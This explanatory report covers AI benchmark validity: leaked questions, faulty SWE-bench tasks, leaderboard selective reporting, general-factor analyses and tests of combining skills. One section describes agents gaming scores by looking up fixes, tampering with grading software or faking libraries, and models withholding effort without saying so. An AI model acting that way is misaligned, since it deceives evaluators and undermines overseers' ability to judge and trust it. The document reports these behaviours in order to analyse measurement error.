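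Progress since 2024 cannot explain this recovery, because the experiment used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. It seems that many of the clauses were ambiguous, and the models reasonably guessed that a stated fact was there for a reason. But a filter that removes clauses a reasonable solver might use will also tend to remove the most tempting distractions. A second AI judge disagreed with GPT-5.5 about many clauses and kept 36% of them, but the drop in scores also disappeared on the clauses it kept. On balance, the original result is poor evidence that even the models of 2024 could not reason, though they still made an error on the kiwi question that a careful pupil would avoid.

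*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 questions and found different weaknesses. The stronger models handled most of the changes well, and only GPT-4o mini collapsed when the questions contained distractions. Models did badly on questions with impossible premises, where the right response is to point out that there is no answer. Exams rarely include such questions, so a high exam score is little evidence that a model can handle them.

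*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, including distorted syntax and visual encodings of the text. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8% and Claude Opus 4.6's by 52%. Some open-weight models (those that anyone can download) scored zero on the harshest distortions. All the models coped fairly well with substituted words. A model may be able to do the mathematics but fail to decode a scrambled problem, so these losses are better evidence of difficulty reading odd formats than of memorised answers.

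### How researchers look for leaked questions

The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on test questions is to search its training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. Developers do this routinely when they filter their data. Outsiders usually can't, because companies rarely publish what they train on. The search also misses paraphrased or translated questions.

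A second method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to text, which tend to be unusually high for passages it has seen many times. Zhang and colleagues found that models that assigned higher probabilities to GSM8K questions also tended to have larger score drops on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. The link is loose, since plain, conventional wording also gets high probabilities. Many commercial models also don't provide these probabilities.

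*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes giving a model the same problem several times in separate sessions. The solutions should vary somewhat if the model works out its answer each time, and repeat if it recalls one. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it would presumably work badly on problems with only one natural solution.

Researchers can also give a model only the name of a question and ask for the solution. If the model can recite it, the solution was almost certainly in its training data. A model that can't recite it may still have learned from a leaked answer. Outsiders have no method that can certify that a public test has stayed out of a model's training data.

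### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

SWE-bench (2023) is a coding benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system gets a report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the report. Hidden tests then check whether the problem is gone and everything else still works. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task. In August 2024 it published 500 that passed the review, under the name SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon quoted their SWE-bench Verified scores with every major release.

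In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, its own selection of tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Others tested for extra features. For one task, the bug report described one bug but the tests covered three.

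The 59.4% applies only to hard tasks, but that is still about 82 of the 500. If no honest solver could pass those, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives a lower estimate of errors in 5–10% of tasks. Even at that rate, most of the differences between the leading models were too small to trust.

Tests can also pass incorrect code. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 code changes written by a system built on GPT-4, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. In another study, of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, an average of 7.8% of the changes that passed were incorrect.

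The second problem was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled when the project had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the code of some fixes from short hints, and Gemini 3 Flash recited the description and fix of one task from its ID. OpenAI selected these as strong examples, so they prove that leaks exist but don't show how much leaks raise the scores.

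Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured something close to that. They disguised the projects without changing how the programs behaved. They renamed files and functions (a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered the code, rewrote parts of it and reworded the reports. Four models, among them GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points. The disguise might have made the tasks harder for anyone, so the team repeated the experiment on tasks that were newer than the models. On those tasks, the models needed more steps when the code was disguised but solved just as many. Familiarity therefore added roughly 6 to 14 points to these models' scores, and perhaps more, because the disguise left the underlying bugs unchanged.

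OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that an automated review flagged 200 tasks as broken and human reviewers flagged 249. In one case, the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

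*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had reported the opposite fault. In an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, the most common problem was lenient tests. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) later repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. After these changes, frontier systems solve almost all the remaining tasks, apart from a hard subset that still separates them. The paper can't rule out that the systems memorised some of the fixes.

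### Selective reporting

Even when the questions are sound, a score can mislead if a company takes many measurements and publishes only the best. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies privately tested many variants there before a release (Meta tested 27 before Llama 4) and published only the best one's score. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites this as a case of selective reporting distorting comparisons between models.

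Suppose a company submits ten equally good variants, and each score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about $1.54\sigma$ above the true value. If $\sigma$ is 10 rating points, the company gains an average of about 15 points over an equally good rival that submits only one model.

The leaderboard's operators disputed the paper, replying that any developer could test models before release and that this helps developers find the version people like best. The reply is partly right, because variants do differ in quality and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. New votes after release should also correct a score that started too high by luck. But they would not remove an advantage gained by fitting a model to the tastes of the site's visitors, and a company that runs more private tests has more chances to do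 that.

### Scores also reflect conduct

People usually read a benchmark score as a measure of what a system can do. This assumes that the system tries to do the task and does it in the intended way. Both assumptions can fail for agents, which are systems that take many steps using tools.

An agent can raise its score by cheating, for example by looking up the published fix for a bug or tampering with the software that grades it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that agents could get around the original test set-up, so the new version blocks such lookups and grades each code change in a clean copy of the environment. A separate audit is still needed to catch some tricks, such as including a fake version of a missing software library in the submitted code.

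A model that withholds effort scores below its ability. For example, a model that can complete 60% of a set of coding tasks might complete only 40% when something in the instructions leads it to do less than its best, without disclosing the difference. A tester who saw only the lower figure would underestimate its ability by a third.

These errors need not cancel out, because their size can differ between models. On a programming test, a model that cheats in half its runs may rank above a better programmer that almost never cheats. Reading transcripts helps, but it takes time, and transcripts contain little evidence when a model does less than it could without saying so.

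### What secrecy and fresh questions repair

Private and newly written questions largely avoid the problem of leaked answers. They also make it harder to tune a system to particular items, since nobody outside the testing team can see them. But the questions are hard to keep secret. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies that run those models, so they held back some extra problems in case of a leak.

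Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Outsiders discovered many of the broken tasks in the SWE-bench family because they could read the tasks, and a private test with the same error rate might go uncorrected for years. One remedy is to publish the questions after a delay. Zhang and colleagues promised to release their questions by June 2025, or earlier if three open models of different origins reached 95%.

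New questions make scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 70% on this year's questions and an older one scored 60% on last year's, the gap may come from the questions, as the ImageNet experiment showed. Testers can avoid this by running both models on both sets while the older model is still available. New sets also tend to be small. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that GPT-5.5 led a new 113-task coding benchmark in May 2026 with 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model. With so few tasks, the margin of error on that gap is about 13 points if one treats the two scores as independent.

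Even a newly written question can be of a familiar type. Training a model on a million school maths problems can raise its scores on both GSM8K and GSM1k, even if none of those problems come from either test. The model would make the same gain on a secret test in the same style, and we could not tell from that result whether it had become better at reasoning or only at problems of that type.

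## Why do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when they test subjects as different as chemistry and programming. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was only somewhat lower for pairs from different categories (0.68) than for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests (0.79).

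A correlation, written $r$, measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no straight-line relationship, and negative if models that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. A rank correlation applies the same calculation to the models' positions in each test's ranking. Both describe differences between models, so neither can be calculated if every model scores 80% on both tests.

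Scores on different benchmarks may rise together because the tests all measure one general ability, but several other causes would produce the same pattern.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single ability, general intelligence or *g*, explained this. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's results on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In people, it accounts for 40 to 50%.

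Principal component analysis is a common way to look for such a dimension. It first rescales each test's scores to have a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

With two tests, one can do this by hand. The total variance is 2. The sum of the two scores, divided by $\sqrt{2}$ to keep the scale the same, has a variance of $1+r$, and their difference, divided in the same way, has a variance of $1-r$. If $r$ is positive, the sum is the first component, and its share of the variance is

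$$\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

Two tests with a correlation of 0.8 therefore give a first component with 90% of the variance. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two completely unrelated tests would give 50%. For $k$ tests that all have the same correlation with each other, the share is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 75% of the variance in scores with two tests but only 54% with twelve, so one can't directly compare these percentages between studies with different numbers of tests.

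A large first component also doesn't prove that a single ability exists. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes between *g* as a statistical regularity, which is well established in people, and *g* as a real capacity that causes the regularity, which psychologists still dispute. Godfrey Thomson raised the main objection to the second view in 1916. If there were a thousand small, unrelated skills and each test drew on a random half of them, any two tests would share about 250 of their 500 skills, and their scores would correlate at about 0.5. The first component of twelve such tests would account for 54% of the variance, even though there is no general ability in this example.

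### The pattern in language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this in language models. The team compared the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tests, and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They then used factor analysis, which is similar to principal component analysis but allows for variation specific to each test. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, and the team interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (skill at predicting the next word of a text). The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as expected with only 29 models, but a second method better suited to small samples gave similar factors.

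Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample: 591 models, left after they removed near-copies from the 3,862 on a public leaderboard. Scores on every pair of the 12 tests were positively correlated, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.99 and an average of 0.73. They expected four separate abilities below the general one, as in a standard theory of human intelligence, but that structure did not fit the data. The structure that fitted had a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and one smaller factor for reading and knowledge.

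Ilić and Gignac suggest some reasons why these correlations are considerably higher than those in people. Many of the tests have hundreds or thousands of questions, and models don't get tired, so their scores contain less random error. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people. The tests were also fairly similar, and none involved spatial ability.

The most recent analysis, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), used scores that Artificial Analysis had collected for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark was strongly related to it.

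The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found do not necessarily contradict the other two teams' results. The factors were positively correlated, at between 0.22 and 0.51, which is compatible with a general factor above them. Several of their tasks also tested next-word prediction directly, which modern benchmarks rarely do. The choice of tests can therefore change the result, and the ADeLe Team warned that the choice of models can too.

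### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures most of the variation, it is tempting to give each model a single number. A simple average won't work, because most models have taken only a few of the benchmarks, and an average would reward models that took the easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which deals with this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

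$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores go from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability. A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty has a shallower slope.

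Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on one scale. Suppose tests X and Y both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 50% on X and 12% on Y. According to the formula, Y is two units harder than X. If another model has only been tested on Y and scored 50%, it is two units more capable than the first model, and its expected score on X is 88%. Ho and colleagues did this for all their data at once, fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They did not use release dates in the calculation, but the estimated capability of the best models still rose steadily, each year by about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

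The numbers on the scale are partly arbitrary. Only the difference between capability and difficulty affects the expected score, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave expected scores unchanged. So would stretching the scale, if the slopes shrank to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, and a score of zero would not mean an absence of ability.

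A ten-point gain has the same effect in the formula wherever it occurs. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per point, it multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.7. That would take one model from 50% to 73% and another from 73% to 88%.

However, these equal steps follow from the choice of curve. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 115 and 130 only because psychologists fitted the scores to a bell curve. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data just as well but would space the models differently. The order would hardly change, since the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple ranking. The essay also describes a more serious problem, which is that people design and choose benchmarks to separate the models available at the time,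 so an apparent acceleration in AI progress might partly reflect a change in the tests. The index therefore seems more reliable for judging which of two models is better than for judging how much better it is.

Epoch AI's index also has practical limits. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and a model's value can shift when new data arrive, even if nobody has retested it. A highly specialised model may get a low value despite being excellent in its own field. Developers can also raise a model's value by preparing it for the benchmarks in the index.

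The index can't establish that a general factor exists, because its formula assumes that one number describes each model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is not strictly true and say they made it for simplicity. Still, how well the formula fits is some evidence for a general factor. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. The index also closely tracks METR's time horizon, a measure based on how long tasks take people. The formula's errors differed by developer. Claude models did better than it predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and often worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

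### One ability or many?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Developers do all this work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

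Both have precedents. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised programs on many language tasks.

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to infer general competence from a score. In the deep world, a high score is a reason to expect success even on tasks the developer never considered, whereas in the contingent world it is a reason to expect success only on the kinds of tasks developers have worked on. A score in the contingent world would still predict scores on other popular benchmarks very well, because developers work on those too.

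Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on its own collection of scores, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight results. The first component explained about half the variance in scores, and its main weights were all positive and fairly similar. The second component gave positive weight to tests in which an agent operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness".

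Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. They should have if a single general ability explained all the scores. But the second component was barely larger than one would expect from random data. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores with estimates from similar models, which may have made the pattern look cleaner than it is. The essay treats the result as only weak evidence for the contingent explanation. It also mentions that developers spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries. This would be odd if only general ability mattered, although specialised training may also improve other skills.

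The two worlds are extremes, and the truth could easily be a mixture, with a strong common ability and some skills that need separate work.

### Later models are better at everything

If a sample includes models from both 2019 and 2025, any two abilities that improved over those years will be correlated. Screen sharpness and battery life would be strongly correlated across laptops from 2005 and 2025, although engineers improved the two separately. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations are higher for benchmarks whose results cover a wide range of release dates.

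Krakauer tested this objection. His data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but fewer than half of the possible scores were available, and only 19 models had results on all five of his main benchmarks. For those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks remained positive, but their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell to 77%.

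Progress over time explains part of the pattern, but not most of it. Among models released at about the same time, those that do better on one test still tend to do better on the others. This doesn't favour the deep explanation, because companies release cheap and expensive models at the same time. A developer with a large budget can pay for better training in mathematics, coding and science, and its models will then be ahead in all three.

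### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
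| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He thinks the general factor peaked while every laboratory was using the same method, training larger models on more data, and then declined as some developers turned to models that reason at length before answering.

The 64% figure comes from only four models, which is far too few to show whether there is a general factor. Four models can differ from each other in at most three independent ways, so even if their scores on four tests were unrelated, the first component would typically account for around 60% of the variance. There could be no general factor, or a strong one that these four models happen not to show. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test the result statistically.

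The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, has slightly better support. In both periods the first component was clearly larger than chance would produce, and a separate test indicated a change in early 2024. But he warns that this test doesn't distinguish a real change in structure from the general upward trend. Saturation might also explain the fall. By 2024 the leading models were scoring about 95% on GSM8K, a school maths test. When scores are that close together, small errors largely determine the models' order, and correlations with other tests fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

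Krakauer also argues that models trade one skill off against another. After removing the first component from the five main benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This average is not evidence of a trade-off, because removing the first component from $k$ equally correlated tests leaves every pair with a correlation of $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.25 for five tests. However, competition maths and graduate-level science still had a positive correlation of 0.59, and school maths and programming had one of 0.53. This suggests two smaller groups of related skills, although a sample of 19 models is too small to establish them firmly.

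### Shared training data

Language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and Krakauer notes that this could produce correlations without any shared mechanism of thought. The correlations would come from differences in the amount or quality of each model's data, since overlap alone would only make the models more alike. A developer that collects more text and cleans it better will probably cover chemistry, law and programming more thoroughly. A larger collection is also likely to contain more leaked test questions on every subject.

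In that case, the general factor would mostly measure how well a model's training data covers the material in the tests. Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and say it may represent achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and expertise, rather than intelligence.

The factor studies can't settle the matter, because they compare finished models and have little information about how those models were trained. Burnell and colleagues found that models with extra training in following instructions tended to do better at reasoning ($r = 0.44$) but worse at predicting the next word of ordinary text ($r = -0.50$). This hints that training can improve one ability while weakening another, which counts against the strictest form of the deep explanation, in which everything improves together. But next-word prediction is a rather special case, because training a model to follow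 instructions deliberately moves it away from that task.

### Does the factor only stand for size?

Large models usually beat small ones on most tests. Developers measure size in parameters, the numbers inside a model that change during training. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and the steepest gains came below about 10 billion parameters.

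Kearns thinks that earlier researchers mistook model size for an ability. He analysed 4,395 open models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. The average rank correlation between the groups was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score predicted by each model's size. In a standard factor analysis, a dominant factor explained 72% of the variance that the groups shared, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

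His alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. Model $j$, with $n_j$ parameters, has several abilities $f_{ij}$, and its adjusted score on test $t$ depends on them:

$$f_{ij}=w_i\log n_j+\varepsilon_{ij},\qquad b'_{tj}=\sum_i L_{ti}f_{ij}+e_{tj}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the effect of size on ability $i$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain. $L_{ti}$ is how much test $t$ draws on ability $i$, and $e_{tj}$ is error specific to the test. The adjustment to the scores allows for guessing and for the S-shaped relationship between ability and percentage correct. In this model no factor dominates, and the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

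Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size, but his own results don't quite support this. When he adjusted the scores but left size out, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The adjustment therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. His model also predicted results on unseen groups of questions with a lower average error than a method based on principal components, 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.64$).

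More than half of the variation in his dominant factor was unrelated to size. After he controlled for size, the remaining correlation was 0.48, about as high as the correlation between mental tests in people. Size may also be a cause of general ability rather than a rival explanation, if adding parameters makes a model better at everything. This is what we would expect to see in the deep world.

### A test that no developer prepared for

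Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that tests an unusual skill with questions that have not leaked, then checking whether models' scores on it follow the general component. A close relationship would favour the deep explanation, because developers could not have worked on the skill separately. Finding no relationship would favour the contingent explanation.

Measuring a model's generality with unusual benchmarks is difficult, because a task that looks unusual to outsiders may be familiar to the model. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention than tests on which they do as well as expected, so a collection of well-known unusual benchmarks would make the models look less general than they are.

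Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to such a test by giving ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests. In the first, the model finds the missing piece of a pattern. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without checking the same box twice, and in the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' combined scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with that average.

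With ten models, the margin of error on the correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true relationship could be as strong as the one between ordinary benchmarks from different categories. The same correlation across thirty models would narrow the range to between −0.28 and 0.44, which would make the pattern test a real exception. Researchers would then need to rule out poor image perception as the cause, since models did worse with pictures than with text on all three tests.

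A training experiment would be more direct. A developer could train several copies of one model, each on a single narrow skill, and then test all the copies on every skill. If a copy trained on 10,000 chemistry problems also became better at interpreting contracts, that would support the deep explanation. The contracts test should use a different answer format from the chemistry problems, since otherwise the copy might only have become better at using that format. Researchers outside the companies can try this on small open models, but the largest models might generalise more widely from the same training.

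## Can a system that has separate skills combine them?

Correlations between benchmarks are calculated from scores on separate tests. They suggest that a model that is good at arithmetic is probably also good at reading German, but they are weaker evidence about tasks that need several skills at once, such as checking the total on a German invoice.

Suppose a model reads such invoices correctly 90% of the time and adds up columns of figures correctly 90% of the time. If a job requires reading one invoice and adding one column, the model will get both right between 80% and 90% of the time, depending on how often the two failures occur on the same job. But if the model must also detect that the total needs checking and carry the right figures from the invoice into the sum, its success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

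A model can fail at a combined task because it chooses the wrong skills or joins them badly, for instance by adding the invoice number to the prices. It can also fail because it makes a mistake in one of many steps, even if every step is the same easy sum. Both failures produce a wrong answer, so the score doesn't distinguish them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) studied how models choose and join skills, and found that it was crucial to recognise that a task is a combination and to match each skill to the right step.

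### Early failures

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues separated failures to combine facts from failures to know them. They asked GPT-3 two-part questions, such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born, and also asked each part separately. Their "compositionality gap" is the share of two-part questions that a model gets wrong among those where it answers both parts correctly when asked separately. The gap was about 40%, and it did not shrink in larger versions of GPT-3, although these knew more single facts. It narrowed when the team had the model write out and answer the intermediate question first.

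Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied longer procedures, including multiplication and logic puzzles, in *Faith and Fate* (2023). GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and did much worse with longer numbers. The team concluded that such models match fragments of calculations they have seen in training instead of applying the whole procedure.

Both results come from older models, which answered immediately or after brief working. Current models reason at length before they answer and can run a program to multiply numbers. But Press's method of testing the parts of a problem as well as the whole is still the clearest way to tell whether a model lacks a skill or fails to combine the skills it has.

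### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *SKILL-MIX*, designed a test of combining skills that is hard to prepare for. They listed 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor, red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and modus ponens (reasoning from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, they pick $k$ skills and one topic at random. The model has to write a sensible text on the topic that uses all $k$ skills in at most $k-1$ sentences, so it can't give each skill its own sentence.

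One question asked for three sentences about duelling that contain a self-serving bias, a metaphor, some everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (inferring that what is true of most members of a group is probably true of a particular member). GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist who is as sure of winning as he is of gravity, infers his own agility from that of other famous duellists, and says that only uneven ground could beat him. It wrote one sentence too many, but corrected this when the researchers told it to check. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

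A text can earn one point for each of the $k$ skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit, for a maximum of $k+3$. GPT-4 graded every text three times, a majority vote decided each point, and the team spot-checked the results. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model earned full marks.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
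|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 42 | 22 | 9 | 8 | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |

The stricter version leaves out 17 common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the text mentions by name.

These figures somewhat overstate how often a model succeeds on a single attempt, because each model wrote three texts per question and the team counted the best. GPT-4's 36% with five skills could correspond to a single-attempt success rate as low as 14%.

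Much of GPT-4's decline also comes from having more chances to miss a skill, so it looks less like a failure to combine them. Its best texts contained 96% of the requested skills when there were two and 84% when there were six. If each of six skills independently had an 84% chance of appearing, all six would appear 35% of the time, not far above the 29% that GPT-4 achieved.

Rankings on Skill-Mix differed from those on ordinary benchmarks. Qwen-14B-Chat had beaten LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on MMLU, GSM8K and a coding test, but when asked to combine two skills, it got full marks on 16% of questions, compared with 28% for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. Xwin-LM-70B had narrowly beaten GPT-4 on a popular chatbot leaderboard, but on Skill-Mix it did about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yu and colleagues suspect that some developers had trained their models on material resembling the leaderboards. The Skill-Mix grades are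 rough, though. When five language researchers marked a small sample, their marks differed from each other by more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks.

### Are there too many combinations to memorise?

One can choose five skills out of 100 in

$$\binom{100}{5} = 75{,}287{,}520$$

ways, and with 100 topics that makes over seven billion possible questions. Nobody could have prepared answers to more than a tiny fraction of them. However, a model's training data contains billions of sentences, and many combinations will occur there by chance, so the count alone doesn't prove that a correct answer is new.

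Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how often this happens. If a typical skill appears in a fraction $p_s$ of short passages, a typical topic in a fraction $p_t$, and there are $L$ passages, the expected number that contain a given topic and a given set of $k$ skills is

$$p_s^k \, p_t \, L.$$

Estimates from an open collection of web text, excluding the common skills, put $p_s$ at no more than 0.0144, $p_t$ at no more than 0.0022 and $L$ at no more than 50 billion. For five skills, the formula then gives 0.07 matching passages per question, so at most 7% of the questions should have a match anywhere in the data. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% in the stricter version, so at least five in every twelve of its successes would be combinations it had never seen. For six skills, at most 0.1% of the questions should have a match, and GPT-4 earned full marks on 8%. For four skills, the formula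 gives almost five matching passages per question, so success on those questions is not evidence that GPT-4 produced a new combination.

The result for five skills is weaker than it sounds because leaving out the common skills would leave only about 40 of the 100 questions. A 12% success rate is then about five successes, too few to establish that the true rate is above 7%. The result for six skills is stronger, even though it rests on two or three successes, because hardly any of those questions would be expected to have a match. Both results assume that skills occur independently, which the team checked only for pairs, and that GPT-4's secret training data resembles the open collection.

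GPT-4 probably did combine skills in ways it had not seen. But a metaphor and a red herring can appear in either order, and neither depends on the other. Mistakes do more damage when later steps depend on earlier ones. If a system misreads a figure on an invoice, for example, every later sum that uses it will be wrong.

### Why larger models should combine more skills

Skill-Mix grew out of *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), in which Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal tried to explain why larger models acquire complex abilities that nobody trained them for. They assumed that understanding a short piece of text takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list, and that a model's errors in predicting text appear as failures to understand some of these pieces.

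In outline, the argument is short. If a model fails on a fraction $\theta$ of pieces that need $k$ skills each, it fails on at most $2\theta$ of all pairs of pieces, and a pair needs $2k$ skills. Experience with training suggests that a model ten times larger, with data to match, makes roughly half as many avoidable errors. The larger model therefore fails on at most

$$2 \times \frac{\theta}{2} = \theta$$

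of the pairs. As Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, summarise the result, a tenfold increase in size makes a model as competent with $2k$ skills as the smaller one was with $k$. Most sets of $2k$ skills never occur together in training, so the theory predicts genuine generalisation.

The theory is general because it doesn't need to specify what combining skills means, but it therefore leaves out how difficult combining them is. Skill-Mix supports the theory's prediction that larger models can combine more skills. Within the LLaMA-2 family, scores dropped off at two skills for the smallest model and at three for the two larger ones. These results are too coarse to test whether the number of skills a model can combine doubles as the theory predicts.

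### Practice with two skills helps with three

Small models might combine skills badly because they lack the ability or because they have had little practice. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested this by training two small models on 13,957 texts in which GPT-4 had successfully used one, two or three skills. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of 48 other skills, from areas such as logic, physics and understanding other minds, which the models had practised only one at a time.

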